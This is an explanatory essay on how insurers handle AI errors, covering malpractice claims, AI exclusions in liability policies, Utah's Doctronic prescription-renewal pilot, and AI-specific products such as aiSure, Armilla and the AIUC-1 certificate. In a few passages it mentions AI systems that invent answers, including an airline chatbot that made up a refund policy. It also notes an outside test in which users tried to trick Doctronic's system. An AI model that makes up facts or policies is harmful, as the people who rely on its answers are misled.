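Nobody appears to have published a usable count of malpractice claims involving AI. In medicine, Risk & Insurance's *Malpractice in the Digital Age* reports a 14% rise in such claims from 2022 to 2024, based on "internal insurer data". The figure means little without a starting number, since a rise from seven claims to eight is also 14%. Physicians' use of AI has grown much faster in recent years, so claims per use may have fallen.

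The best place to look for malpractice cases in which AI contributed to the harm would be Candello, whose database covers one-third of US malpractice cases, according to its parent CRICO. Candello (2025) used more than 12,000 cases to examine how AI might affect diagnosis, but it focused on where AI could reduce harm and costs. To identify the cases in which AI contributed to the harm, somebody would have to record which tool the physician used in each case and what output it gave.

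Every year the broker EPIC surveys 13 insurers that together cover more than 80% of the 200 largest American law firms. In the 2026 survey, seven of them reported an increase in AI-related claims over the past year. Eileen Garczynski, who wrote the survey, says that in earlier years underwriters worried about AI but weren't seeing claims (Snape, 2026, *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*).

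That is good evidence that AI-related claims exist, but it doesn't show how many there are, because an insurer that went from no claims to one counts the same as one that went from ten to fifty. Insurers may also differ in what they count as "AI-related." Conflicts of interest remain the largest cause of malpractice claims against law firms.

AI's part in an error can easily go unrecorded. The patient may not know that the physician used it. The physician signs the note, so an AI scribe's mistake looks like hers, and by the time anyone sues, the practice may have deleted the audio. Whoever codes the file may label it "missed diagnosis" and have no field for the software's role. Claims closing now also typically concern care from 2024 or earlier, when fewer physicians used AI and the tools were different.

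### Following the tool and overriding it

Under American malpractice law, a physician is negligent if she falls short of what a reasonably competent physician in her specialty would have done, whether or not she uses AI. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) says that the physician generally remains liable, that hospitals may share the liability depending on the facts, and that the companies selling the tools have limited exposure. If so, the physician's insurer will often pay for an AI system's mistakes, so it has more reason than the developer's insurer to find out how good the system is.

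Suppose an AI tool flags a possible hemorrhage on a head scan, and the radiologist dismisses the alert. If the patient was bleeding, his lawyer can tell the jury that the tool had flagged it. AJMC reports that jurors can hold a radiologist more liable for disagreeing with an AI tool that turns out to be right, but may be more forgiving if the tool raises false alarms or misses things.

That gives her a reason to defer to the alert. But in The Doctors Company's *Artificial Intelligence Resources*, the company's chief executive, Richard Anderson, warns that a physician could be liable if she follows an AI system against her own judgment and the standard of care.

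Physicians may follow AI only when it recommends what their colleagues would do anyway. For example, a system might correctly advise half the usual dose of a blood thinner for a particular patient. The usual dose would be worse for the patient but safer for the physician's insurer, because if the patient bleeds to death, she has done what most physicians do. If she follows the advice and the patient has a stroke anyway, she will struggle to defend departing from normal practice.

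The standard of care may change, and at some point a radiologist who reads scans without AI may have to justify that choice. In *When the Patient Gets the Preview*, an article for the malpractice insurers' trade association, Boerger notes a concern that plaintiffs will blame some physicians for relying on AI and others for failing to use it.

Insurers could influence the standard of care for AI scribes, because courts consider what competent physicians customarily do. If the large malpractice insurers all required physicians to read a scribe's note before signing it, nearly everyone would, and a patient's lawyer could argue that any lapse was negligent. In anesthesia, the profession wrote the standard and insurers rewarded doctors for following it, whereas insurers are publishing detailed checklists for scribes while practice is still unsettled. The Doctors Company may insist that its guidelines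 are not rules partly to stop lawyers from using them against its policyholders.

A strict rule on human review would also put the blame for errors on the physician. The more firmly an insurer insists that she check everything, the easier it is to show that she was careless when she misses an error. She would be responsible for catching mistakes at a rate that nobody has shown physicians can sustain through a long day of reviewing mostly correct notes.

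### Silent coverage and the exclusions

Insurance lawyers call it silent coverage when a policy covers a loss from AI because nothing in it excludes AI. This suits policyholders until they have a claim that doesn't clearly fit the policy. The outcome may then depend on wording that predates the technology, as Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology* points out.

Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, recalls that some twenty years ago insurers found that their standard policies covered data breaches, a risk they had never priced. They added exclusions and sold separate cyber policies. They are now going through the same steps with AI, but faster.

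The main exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of the data company Verisk that drafts the standard forms behind most American general liability policies. ISO published them in July 2025 for use from January 2026, and insurers can choose whether to add them. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes libel) "arising out of" generative AI. Its definition of generative AI includes any machine-learning model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, such as text, images and code. A second form removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and a third applies to a business's products and finished work.

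These forms do not change the professional liability policies of most doctors and lawyers. General liability insurance covers accidents such as a client tripping over a cable in a lawyer's office. Bad legal advice falls under professional liability insurance, a separate policy that insurers often call errors and omissions (E&O).

W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, went further. According to Jones Day (2026), its "Artificial Intelligence Exclusion (Absolute)" is for E&O policies and policies that protect a company's directors and officers. It excludes losses "based on, arising out of, or attributable to" the use of AI, and its definition of AI begins with "any machine-based system". A program that reads scans and gives only a probability of cancer might fall outside ISO's definition of generative AI, but it would be much harder to argue that it falls outside Berkley's definition of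 AI.

The most recent count of filings comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors. It found 4,078 state records of generative AI exclusions up to July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were in force (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). A year earlier there had been none. Almost all the exclusions were for types of insurance that small businesses commonly buy, including E&O.

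The count overstates the number of different exclusions, because an insurer that files the same one in 49 states and the District of Columbia creates 50 records. About 82 exclusions filed that widely would account for the whole total. A form can also be "in force" without having been approved, since some states let an insurer use a form once it has filed it. But the count probably misses many exclusions written by surplus lines insurers, which generally don't have to file their forms.

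A filing also doesn't show how many customers have the exclusion. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026; CGL is commercial general liability) says Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed the ISO forms or their own equivalents by April. But its figure of 2,369 is again a count of filings, not policies. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, said in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

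Malpractice insurers have considered exclusions too. In December 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association's *Medical Malpractice Committee* (2025) noted that brokers were interested in AI exclusions, and put off its discussion of AI.

Insurers can also remove cover without adding an exclusion. The law firm Fenwick, writing for policyholders in *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, warns that some insurers have narrowed the definitions in their basic policy forms, so a policy that appears neutral about AI can still leave it out. A company whose policies have different exclusions may find that none of them covers a particular loss. A few insurers now sell policies that expressly cover AI losses, but Fenwick considers these to be at an early stage.

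### A consultant's report

A hypothetical consultant inspects a warehouse to determine how much weight its upper floor can bear, and calculates 125 pounds per square foot. She asks a language model to draft the report from her notes. The draft gives the limit as 250, and she signs it without noticing the error. Her client fills the floor with stock, and part of the floor collapses. A worker breaks his leg, and the client loses $600,000 of business during the repairs.

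The client's claim for lost business is about bad advice, so it falls under her professional policy. If that policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer should treat the wrong number like any other error, unless it argues that an unchecked report isn't a professional service. If the policy contains Berkley's exclusion, she would almost certainly have to pay for the loss herself.

The worker's broken leg is bodily injury, which general liability insurance covers, although consultants' policies often exclude injuries caused by professional advice. If this consultant's policy doesn't, but includes the CG 40 47 exclusion, the insurer has to show that the injury "arises out of" generative AI. American courts often read that phrase broadly, requiring only some causal connection, but they also tend to read unclear exclusions against the insurer that wrote them. The insurer would argue that the model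 produced the wrong number, while the consultant would blame the injury on her own failure to read the report. Both explanations are true, and the broad reading favors the insurer.

Some exclusions are even broader. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes one that applies to claims "in any way involving any actual or alleged use" of generative AI by the policyholder. Small changes to the story show how much the wording matters. These outcomes are likely, but courts in different states could disagree.

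| What the model did | "Arising out of" | "In any way involving" |
|---|---|---|
| Changed 125 to 250 | Probably excluded | Excluded |
| Repeated the consultant's own wrong figure | Open to dispute | Excluded |
| Fixed the grammar in an unrelated chapter | Probably covered | Insurer could refuse |
| Nothing, but the client alleges that it wrote the report | Covered | Insurer could refuse |

In the second row, the consultant would have made the same mistake without AI, so an exclusion that applies there penalizes her for using AI, regardless of the danger it poses.

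The insurer also has to prove what happened, perhaps two years later. The consultant's drafts will show that the model introduced the error if she kept them, but otherwise it may be impossible to tell. The client's lawyer wants the insurer to pay, and so has good reason to accuse her of negligence and leave AI out of the complaint. Fenwick notes that cover usually depends on the legal nature of the claim, not the technology behind it. Exclusions could therefore make AI errors even harder to find in claims files.

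### Verdict or refusal to judge

John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Such exclusions also leave it unclear what the insurers think of AI.

The exclusions can partly be read as a judgment that AI is unsafe, made by companies that lose money if they are wrong. Lyons gives the example of a faulty AI inspection system on a production line, which could turn one bad unit into thousands of identical claims. An insurer that excludes AI for that reason is judging the technology as a whole.

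But these clauses look much more like a refusal to judge without data than a verdict on safety. They don't distinguish between systems, and treat a model that has drafted a million correct reports the same as one released yesterday. The timing also makes a verdict based on experience unlikely. ISO published its forms the year before EPIC's survey first found lawyers' insurers reporting AI claims, and Lyons describes an exposure with little loss history to model. Lam explains that exclusions give underwriters flexibility, and that without them "they might just walk away from the risk."

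The insurers who might be expected to know most about professional errors have mostly kept covering AI, but that isn't an endorsement either. The Doctors Company's promise to defend its physicians doesn't depend on which tool they used, so it wouldn't help a hospital choose between two AI tools for reading scans. Competition may explain some of the insurers' tolerance. Garczynski says insurers have abundant capacity to cover lawyers, and Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted by Jergler, thinks aggressive exclusions could make an insurer's policies less attractive.

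An optional exclusion could still become a way of judging AI, because an underwriter can add it to one customer's policy and leave it off another's. Haynes Boone, which advises policyholders, says an AI exclusion may be negotiable. McMullin expects some insurers to cover the risk for an extra premium instead of excluding it. If an insurer dropped the exclusion only for customers who could show how often their AI system fails, their clients could infer something about the system from the missing exclusion. But the policy would look the same if a customer had got the exclusion dropped by threatening to go to a competitor.

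## Utah's AI prescription renewals and their malpractice policy

Patients in Utah can pay $4 to have an AI system renew a prescription. Doctronic, the company that runs the system, says it has malpractice insurance that covers the AI itself, whereas most physicians' policies don't mention AI. One might expect an insurer to examine an AI before covering it by name, but hardly anything about this policy is public. The safeguards that are public come from Doctronic's agreement with the state.

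### How a renewal works

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the renewal steps. The patient proves her identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares it with records in Surescripts, a national prescription database, and then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent health changes. If it finds no problem, it sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new medicine or change a dose.

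The system must refer a case to a Utah physician if the answers conflict, the case is complicated or the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose. The patient and the pharmacist can also ask for a physician at any point.

The agreement lists 192 medicines, from blood pressure tablets to vitamin E. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion must have missed some drugs, because the same memo proposes requiring recent blood tests for the blood thinners on the list and for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. It also proposes removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

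Surescripts shows what pharmacies have dispensed, but not laboratory results or a physician's notes. The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's medical records, but recommended that the company only encourage patients to share them. One reason was that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict rule would exclude many of them.

### What the state waived and what it required

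The parties signed the agreement in October 2025 for 12 months, with one extension allowed, and the service opened in mid-December. Utah's licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for letting its AI authorize renewals without a license. It also promised not to discipline physicians merely because their names appear on renewals that the AI approved. Doctronic doesn't have to keep a medical record for each patient and make it available to the patient, as a telehealth provider normally would.

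In return, the company must report every month how many renewals the AI approved and refused, and how often physicians agreed. It must also report complaints and any harm it learns of. These reports include the number of uses, which studies of anesthesia claims lacked. They would be very useful to an insurer, but nobody has said whether Doctronic's insurer receives them.

Physicians review the AI's decisions in three phases. In the first, a physician approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, physicians review 1,000 more renewals after the prescriptions have gone out. In the third, they review only a sample, which is 5–10% a month under the agreement and 10% according to the company.

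The signed agreement ended the first phase after 250 patients in total. Doctronic's founders told Nolan (2026) of a stricter rule, which required 250 renewals in each category of medicine (*As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn*). As of April, the system had to complete 250 renewals in each of nine drug classes and had not yet done so, according to Deseret News (2026).

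The founders told Nolan that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year, but use has been far lower. Patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to state data summarized in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). If only completed renewals count toward the 250, at most two of the nine classes could have left the first phase by the end of September.

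### What is known about the malpractice policy

Doctronic told Nolan that it has a unique malpractice policy covering the AI, and that the policy ensures the AI is held to the same legal standards as a doctor. Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) repeats the company's description of the policy as the first of its kind. The policy's insurer, limit and exclusions are not public, nor is whether the insurer tested the system.

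Doctronic's claim about legal standards is wrong because courts and legislatures decide what standard applies to the AI. If Doctronic fails to meet that standard, the malpractice policy can only help pay the resulting damages.

Utah did not require the policy. The agreement requires Doctronic to have adequate financial resources and to protect the state against claims, but it has no clause on insurance. A Kansas physician, by contrast, needs a policy of a stated size to keep her license.

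The drug list, identity checks, referrals and physician review all appear in Doctronic's own proposal, which the state made binding. The insurer may have asked for some of these safeguards, for others that have not been made public, or for none at all.

From the fact that Doctronic is insured, a patient or a hospital can infer only that some insurer accepted some part of the risk at some price. Whether the policy is evidence that the system is safe depends on its terms. A $5 million limit with no special exclusions would suggest that the insurer had some confidence in the system. A policy that excluded renewals no physician had reviewed would cover little beyond ordinary physician malpractice, but Doctronic could still truthfully say it was insured.

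The insurer also had little reason to test the system before such a small pilot. Suppose the AI made a harmful error in 1.2% of renewals, a terrible rate. Six hundred renewals would then harm about seven patients. If 2% of those patients made a claim, slightly more than the share of negligent injuries that led to claims in New York in 1984, the insurer would expect 0.14 claims and have an 87% chance of seeing none. An insurer could therefore cover the pilot and keep the premium without learning whether the AI was safe.

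Doctronic's terms of service may further reduce the risk. In its May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected to a clause saying that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also cap damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever is greater. At $4 a renewal, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the cap above $200. By comparison, the average malpractice payment in Washington State was nearly $800,000.

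If courts enforced the cap, the insurer would owe almost nothing beyond defense costs, even for the worst error. A low premium would then reflect the terms of service more than the quality of the AI. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. But according to Nonalgorithmic, researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine at the end of August still described terms that cap damages and require individual arbitration.

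### What 250 clean renewals can show

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals in one drug class and find no harmful error. The true rate could still be well above zero. If the system makes a harmful error at rate *p*, the chance of 250 renewals without one is

(1 − *p*)²⁵⁰

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%. At 95% confidence, then, the review rules out rates above 1.2% and nothing lower. Statisticians have a shortcut for this called the rule of three: after *n* cases with no error, the upper limit is about 3/*n*. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3.)

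| Renewals reviewed with no harmful error | Highest plausible rate | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| 250, one drug class | 1.2% | 83 |
| 1,250, after the second phase | 0.24% | 417 |
| 2,250, nine classes combined | 0.13% | 750 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 |

A system that harmed one patient in 500 would have a 61% chance of getting through 250 renewals without harming anyone. Pooling the nine classes narrows the range of plausible harm rates, but only if the system is about equally reliable in all of them, and a good record on vitamins is weak evidence that it is reliable on blood thinners.

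If physicians reviewed only 10% of renewals after the first 1,250 reviews, it would take another 287,500 renewals to bring the reviewed total to 30,000. At the pace of January through September, that would take more than 90 years, and the developer would have replaced the model many times by then.

Physicians have so far flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns, and in each case both reviewers disagreed with the AI. Nonalgorithmic does not give the number reviewed. If it was under 600, the rate was above 2%; if physicians reviewed all 2,317 requests, it was about 0.6%. The flags do not show that patients were harmed, and Doctronic reports no adverse events. But the company can report only the harm it hears about, and a patient who gets worse at home may never connect it with the renewal.

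Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing Doctronic's figures on the state's behalf. An earlier update from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, said that the company had rated its disagreements with physicians as no worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". It also mentioned an outside test that found possible weaknesses when users tried to trick the system.

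### Agreement with physicians

Doctronic's best-known figure, that its AI matches human clinicians 99.2% of the time, comes from a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits with both founders among its authors. The figure measures agreement on treatment plans. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of visits. Experts who reviewed the cases with different diagnoses thought the AI had done better in 36.1% of them.

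The study is decent evidence that the AI can suggest sensible treatment for common complaints, but it did not test renewals. An urgent-care clinician has to work out what is wrong with a patient today, while a renewal depends on whether anything has changed since the original prescription. The company reports 97% agreement for renewals in the pilot.

An AI could agree with physicians on 99.2% of renewals and still be useless, because most requests are easy. If physicians would refuse eight requests in every 1,000, a program that approved everything would reach 99.2% agreement while missing every case that mattered. An insurer would want to know how many of those eight the AI caught. The best test would be to give it a few thousand requests that physicians had already decided to refuse, which would take much less work than waiting for them to turn up.

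Physicians can also miss what the AI misses. Metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, can be dangerous for a patient whose kidneys are failing. If she doesn't know they are failing and the reviewing physician sees only her answers and pharmacy record, both the physician and the AI will probably approve the renewal, and the report will count it as an agreement.

### The physicians' objections and the company's case

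On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended immediately suspending the program. It had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. The board argued that each renewal is a clinical decision because a physician may need to adjust the dose or notice a side effect. It added that patients who keep renewing without an assessment can stay on the wrong treatment for years.

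The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials answered that the pilot was already operating safely because a physician was still approving every renewal, and that several medical professionals had reviewed it before launch. The physician's approval was a good reason not to be alarmed in April, but it didn't address the board's main worry about the AI renewing prescriptions by itself.

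John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Nolan that even a small error rate can harm many people at scale. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026) reports that the Utah Academy of Family Physicians also objected, but quotes Lance Downing, a Stanford physician who did not think renewals were "necessarily a risky or even impressive task".

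Doctronic argues that patients are also harmed when they can't get a renewal. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle says that patients' failure to take their medicines causes more than $100 billion a year in avoidable US medical costs, and that about 30% of this comes from trouble renewing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy adds that ordinary renewals are often less careful than the board implied in its letter. A covering clinician may approve a queue of requests after a brief look, and a Utah pharmacist can give an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. But the office concedes that missing information matters most in chronic illness, which the pilot treats.

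Much of this argument depends on how the AI compares with the care patients would otherwise get. Some would see a good family physician, while others would run out of medication. Nobody has measured that comparison, because the state left most measures of benefit for the later phases.

A malpractice insurer would consider only one side of that comparison. A patient who has a stroke after the AI wrongly renews a drug may sue Doctronic, but one who has a stroke because she ran out of blood pressure tablets has nobody obvious to sue. The insurer would therefore prefer an AI that refuses or refers every doubtful request, even if more patients went without their medicine.

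### Whom a patient could sue

Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace it is unclear whether the company behind an AI is responsible for its mistakes the way a prescribing physician would be. Courts have not settled the question, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet."

The agreement does not settle the question either, since it preserves whatever legal remedies an injured patient has without specifying them. The physician whose name is on the renewal is protected from discipline but not from a lawsuit. In the first phase she has reviewed the request, so her position is much like that of any physician who uses AI, but later she may never have seen it. It is not publicly known whether Doctronic's policy would cover her too.

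Arbitration could keep the question open for a long time. If patients have to bring their claims individually to a private arbitrator, the outcomes won't set precedents for courts, and other insurers may never hear of them. Doctronic's insurer would know the outcomes, which would give it an advantage in pricing the next policy.

The FDA declined to comment on Utah's program and said the issue was outside its purview, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Doctronic's executives would not tell reporters whether they had sought the agency's permission, according to a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The tool's FDA status could matter to a physician whose malpractice insurer distinguishes between FDA-approved tools and experimental ones.

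Mello thinks most of the drugs in the pilot are low risk, and worries more about AI spreading into uses nobody originally had in mind. Utah has already let another company, Legion Health, renew some psychiatric medicines. In October 2026, Utah authorized an AI to issue first-time prescriptions for acne, with a physician reviewing every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by two more companies, Nolla and August AI.

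*Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state brought in outside evaluators at the same time. This partly answers Mello's earlier complaint that there were no plans for an independent evaluation of the Doctronic pilot, which *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, summarizes. If an evaluator published error rates, every insurer could use them, including those that had never dealt with Doctronic.

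### Garfield.Law in England

The insurance of Garfield.Law, an AI law firm in England, is easier for outsiders to judge. The firm uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The SRA, which regulates solicitors, authorized it in 2025. Clients must approve each step, and the system may not suggest case law because it might invent cases. Named solicitors remain responsible for its work.

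Garfield needs the same professional indemnity insurance as other firms the SRA regulates, with the same minimum limits and short list of permitted exclusions. Its clients therefore know roughly what its policy covers without having seen it, unlike Doctronic patients, who don't know whether their renewals are covered.

This protects Garfield's clients well, but it is weak evidence about the AI. The known restrictions on the system came from the regulator, as they did in Utah. Because a mishandled claim for an unpaid invoice will rarely cost the client more than £10,000, an insurer could comfortably cover the firm without finding out how often its AI makes mistakes.

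## Policies that rest on testing the AI system

A few companies test AI systems, or use other people's tests, before they sell cover. Munich Re insures promises about a system's accuracy. Armilla insures against lawsuits that follow an error. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) issues a certificate that can help a vendor get insurance.

### aiSure and the agreed target

Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has offered insurance against AI errors since 2018. With the aiSure product, a vendor can promise clients that its system will perform to an agreed level, and Munich Re covers the compensation the vendor owes them if it doesn't. Companies can also insure systems they use themselves.

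In a hypothetical example, a vendor promises a bank that its system will stop 99.9% of card fraud by value. Criminals attempt $50 million of fraud in a year, so the promise allows the system to miss $50,000. It misses $300,000, and the insurance pays the $250,000 difference. Munich Re says its AI policies "require no legal liability element", so the bank doesn't have to sue anyone or prove negligence.

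One customer is TWAICE, whose software estimates the condition of electric car batteries. Without such software, a manufacturer has to take the battery out to test it, according to Carrier Management (2022). Other customers are Deep Instinct, a cybersecurity company, and Sustaind, which tracks changes in legal requirements across more than 120 countries. Sustaind comes closest to professional services, since companies also pay lawyers for that work. The podcast Data Science Conversations mentions a guarantee of 100% accuracy in finding faults in solar panels. The guarantee allows no missed faults, but the system may still miss some.

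Mixides (2026), in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*, reports that the insurer Mosaic now sells cover based on aiSure's risk evaluations, with a limit of 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars. The accuracy target varies from contract to contract, according to The Royal Gazette. A hospital therefore learns little from Munich Re's backing of a system unless it knows the target. A vendor could insure a promise of 80% accuracy, probably for a lower premium than a promise of 99%.

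This kind of insurance works best where the policyholder can find the system's errors quickly. A bank learns about missed fraud when the cardholder complains, and an engineer can take out a battery and test it. But a hospital may not learn for years that a system missed a tumor. To measure the system's accuracy during the policy year, the hospital would have to pay physicians to reread a sample of scans, and they might miss the same tumors.

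### Armilla's liability policy

Armilla, a Canadian company founded in 2020, sells insurance that looks more like a malpractice policy. As a coverholder at Lloyd's of London, it issues policies on behalf of insurers there, who pay the claims. According to its entry on the Lloyd's website, it draws on its own evaluations of AI models when it underwrites. Armilla began with something closer to a warranty and moved to liability cover because customers wanted broader protection, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

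The policy covers legal costs and damages when an AI system underperforms and somebody suffers a loss. Armilla gives hallucinations, or made-up answers, as one example of underperformance. The policy also covers defamation, leaks of confidential information and an AI agent's failure to pass a case to a human. Unless the policy states an accuracy figure, the insurer and the policyholder could disagree about what counts as underperformance, because a system that is right 97% of the time may be working as intended even when it misses a tumor.

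In January, Armilla raised its limit to $25 million per organization (Armilla, 2026), but it also limits cover to $5 million per model, so a hospital that relies on one model has only $5 million. Claims of $7 million a year against the hypothetical labor-ward system would exceed that. Armilla doesn't appear to name its customers or publish a schedule for retesting their systems.

In a newer arrangement with the Lloyd's insurer Chaucer, Armilla covers AI losses under a separate policy from cyber losses. As a useful side effect, someone has to decide which losses came from the AI, and ordinary malpractice files rarely record that.

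### AIUC-1 and its certificate

AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to insure, audit and certify AI agents, according to Fortune (2025). Agents are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The company's standard, AIUC-1, covers areas such as security, privacy and reliability.

AIUC describes its certification process in *Response to Consultation*, which it sent to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system) in July 2026. Auditors accredited by AIUC check the vendor's safeguards, while AIUC tests the AI system, reviews the results and issues the certificate. Schellman was the first accredited auditor (Schellman, 2026), and Sensiba lists several more, including BDO and Grant Thornton.

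The certificate pays nothing if the system fails. A vendor has to buy insurance separately, although the certificate should make that easier. Trout and colleagues put the highest limits on standalone AI policies at $50 million.

| | aiSure | Armilla | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is tested | Accuracy on an agreed task | AI models that clients want to insure | The agent and its safeguards |
| Who tests | Munich Re evaluates the risk | Armilla | AIUC, with outside auditors checking safeguards |
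| How often | Performance in use decides payment, so measurement must continue | Apparently no public schedule | Tests every three months, audit every year |
| What triggers payment | Missing the agreed target | A loss or claim caused by underperformance | Nothing, since it is a certificate |
| Limit | 15 million through Mosaic | $25 million per organization, $5 million per model | Depends on any policy bought separately |

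### Hallucinations under AIUC-1

Suppose a vendor sells law firms an AI agent that answers legal questions and cites cases. Under requirement D001 of AIUC-1, the vendor must have safeguards against hallucinations. The vendor adds a filter that looks up each cited case in a legal database and blocks the answer if the case isn't there.

The vendor then has to prove that the filter exists. The standard requires "code or configuration showing groundedness validation", according to *AI grounding verification*, a guide from Prediction Guard, which sells such filters. An accredited auditor reviews that evidence.

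Under Requirement D002, outside experts test the agent for hallucinations at least every three months. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, a copy of the requirement, marks it as mandatory. The test report must describe the method and findings and give deadlines for fixing problems. AIUC currently runs these tests.

Say AIUC asks the legal agent 1,000 questions. It finds no fictitious cases, but in 12 answers the agent cites a real case that doesn't support its point. The filter couldn't have caught those errors, because the cases are in the database. The vendor adds a second check that compares each answer with the text of the cases it cites, and AIUC tests the agent again.

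According to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide on the website of the customer-service agent Fin, the vendor receives a certificate, a full report and a website badge when the evidence and tests are complete. The vendor also needs a written plan for hallucinations that cost customers a lot of money (requirement E003).

The text of D002 doesn't set a maximum hallucination rate. Trout and colleagues say certification depends on meeting benchmarks, but the badge doesn't show how many errors the vendor was allowed, so a law firm would have to ask for the report. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, advises buyers to also ask for the latest quarterly test results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

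### Why past losses are a weak guide

Insurers would need fewer tests if they had good records of AI losses. But they have few claims to study, and many of those will take years to close. Lawsuits often settle privately, and Trout and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents rarely, if ever, give exact costs.

Vendors and deployers have much better records, including detailed logs of their own systems' failures, but they mostly keep them private. Some failures are never recorded because an agent that gives a plausible wrong answer, unlike a program that crashes, appears to be working.

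Insurers also have a reason not to share what they know, because an insurer that understands a new risk before its competitors can make a lot of money from it. Trout and colleagues reply that AI loss data goes out of date within months, so an insurer gains little by keeping it secret. They want insurers to build a shared database that records the system version, the harm, the estimated loss and the cause. They also want governments to require reports of severe incidents and to set up an anonymous reporting service like NASA's for aviation.

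Two indexes compiled by AIUC, one of AI incidents and one of AI use, show how quickly a record can become misleading. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year, while use grew about 4.5-fold each year. Over the two years, incidents therefore rose about fourfold and use about twentyfold, so incidents per use fell by about 80%. An insurer that based its 2025 price per use on the 2023 incident rate would have charged about five times too much, if the average incident cost the same.

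The average cost of an error may have changed too. Trout and colleagues contrast an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with a 2025 lawsuit in which a solar company blamed Google's AI search for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. They warn that their indexes are too noisy for strong conclusions. Still, an insurer relying only on old claims could easily misjudge both the number of errors and their cost.

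### Test scores in the pricing formula

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (July 2026) proposes using test scores until better claims data exists. Its lead author, Cristian Trout, works for AIUC, which could profit if insurers take this advice. The paper's disclosure says that three authors work for AIUC, but the title page lists four.

The authors propose this pricing formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

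Severity is the cost of an incident, probability is the chance of one each time someone uses the system, and exposure is the amount of use. The system factor raises or lowers the premium according to the system's design and safeguards, and the sector factor reflects the kind of work the system does. Accumulation is an extra charge for losses that could affect many policyholders at once. Dividing by one minus the profit margin adds the insurer's profit.

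An insurer has to estimate the probability of failure from performance evaluations, not from red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. Red teaming can show how bad a failure might get, but it doesn't give an ordinary error rate. Schellman and Sensiba both emphasize the thousands of adversarial tests behind an AIUC-1 certificate. An agent that fails 2% of those tests might fail far less often when lawyers ask it ordinary questions, so an insurer shouldn't use 2% as the probability of failure.

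Exposure should also be easier to measure than it is for a surgeon. A model provider already counts how often its customers use a model, and could pass the figure to the insurer with the customer's permission.

The formula has no separate term for the insurer's own expenses, so the profit margin would have to cover them. It could also count some factors twice. If testers measure the error rate with all the safeguards switched on, the score already reflects them, and a further discount for having them would make the premium too low. The sector factor could overlap with severity in the same way, because the cost of a missed tumor already reflects the system's use in medicine.

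### The chance that an error brings a claim

The tests don't measure how many errors lead to claims or how much those claims cost. Suppose the hypothetical chest-scan system that missed 3% of tumors in a test (60 of 2,000) reads 10,000 scans with a tumor each year. The insurer assumes that 2% of missed tumors lead to a claim and that each claim costs $450,000, which is close to the Washington State average for paid and unpaid claims together, including defense costs.

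expected yearly cost = error rate × uses × chance that an error brings a claim × cost per claim

= 3% × 10,000 × 2% × $450,000 = $2.7 million

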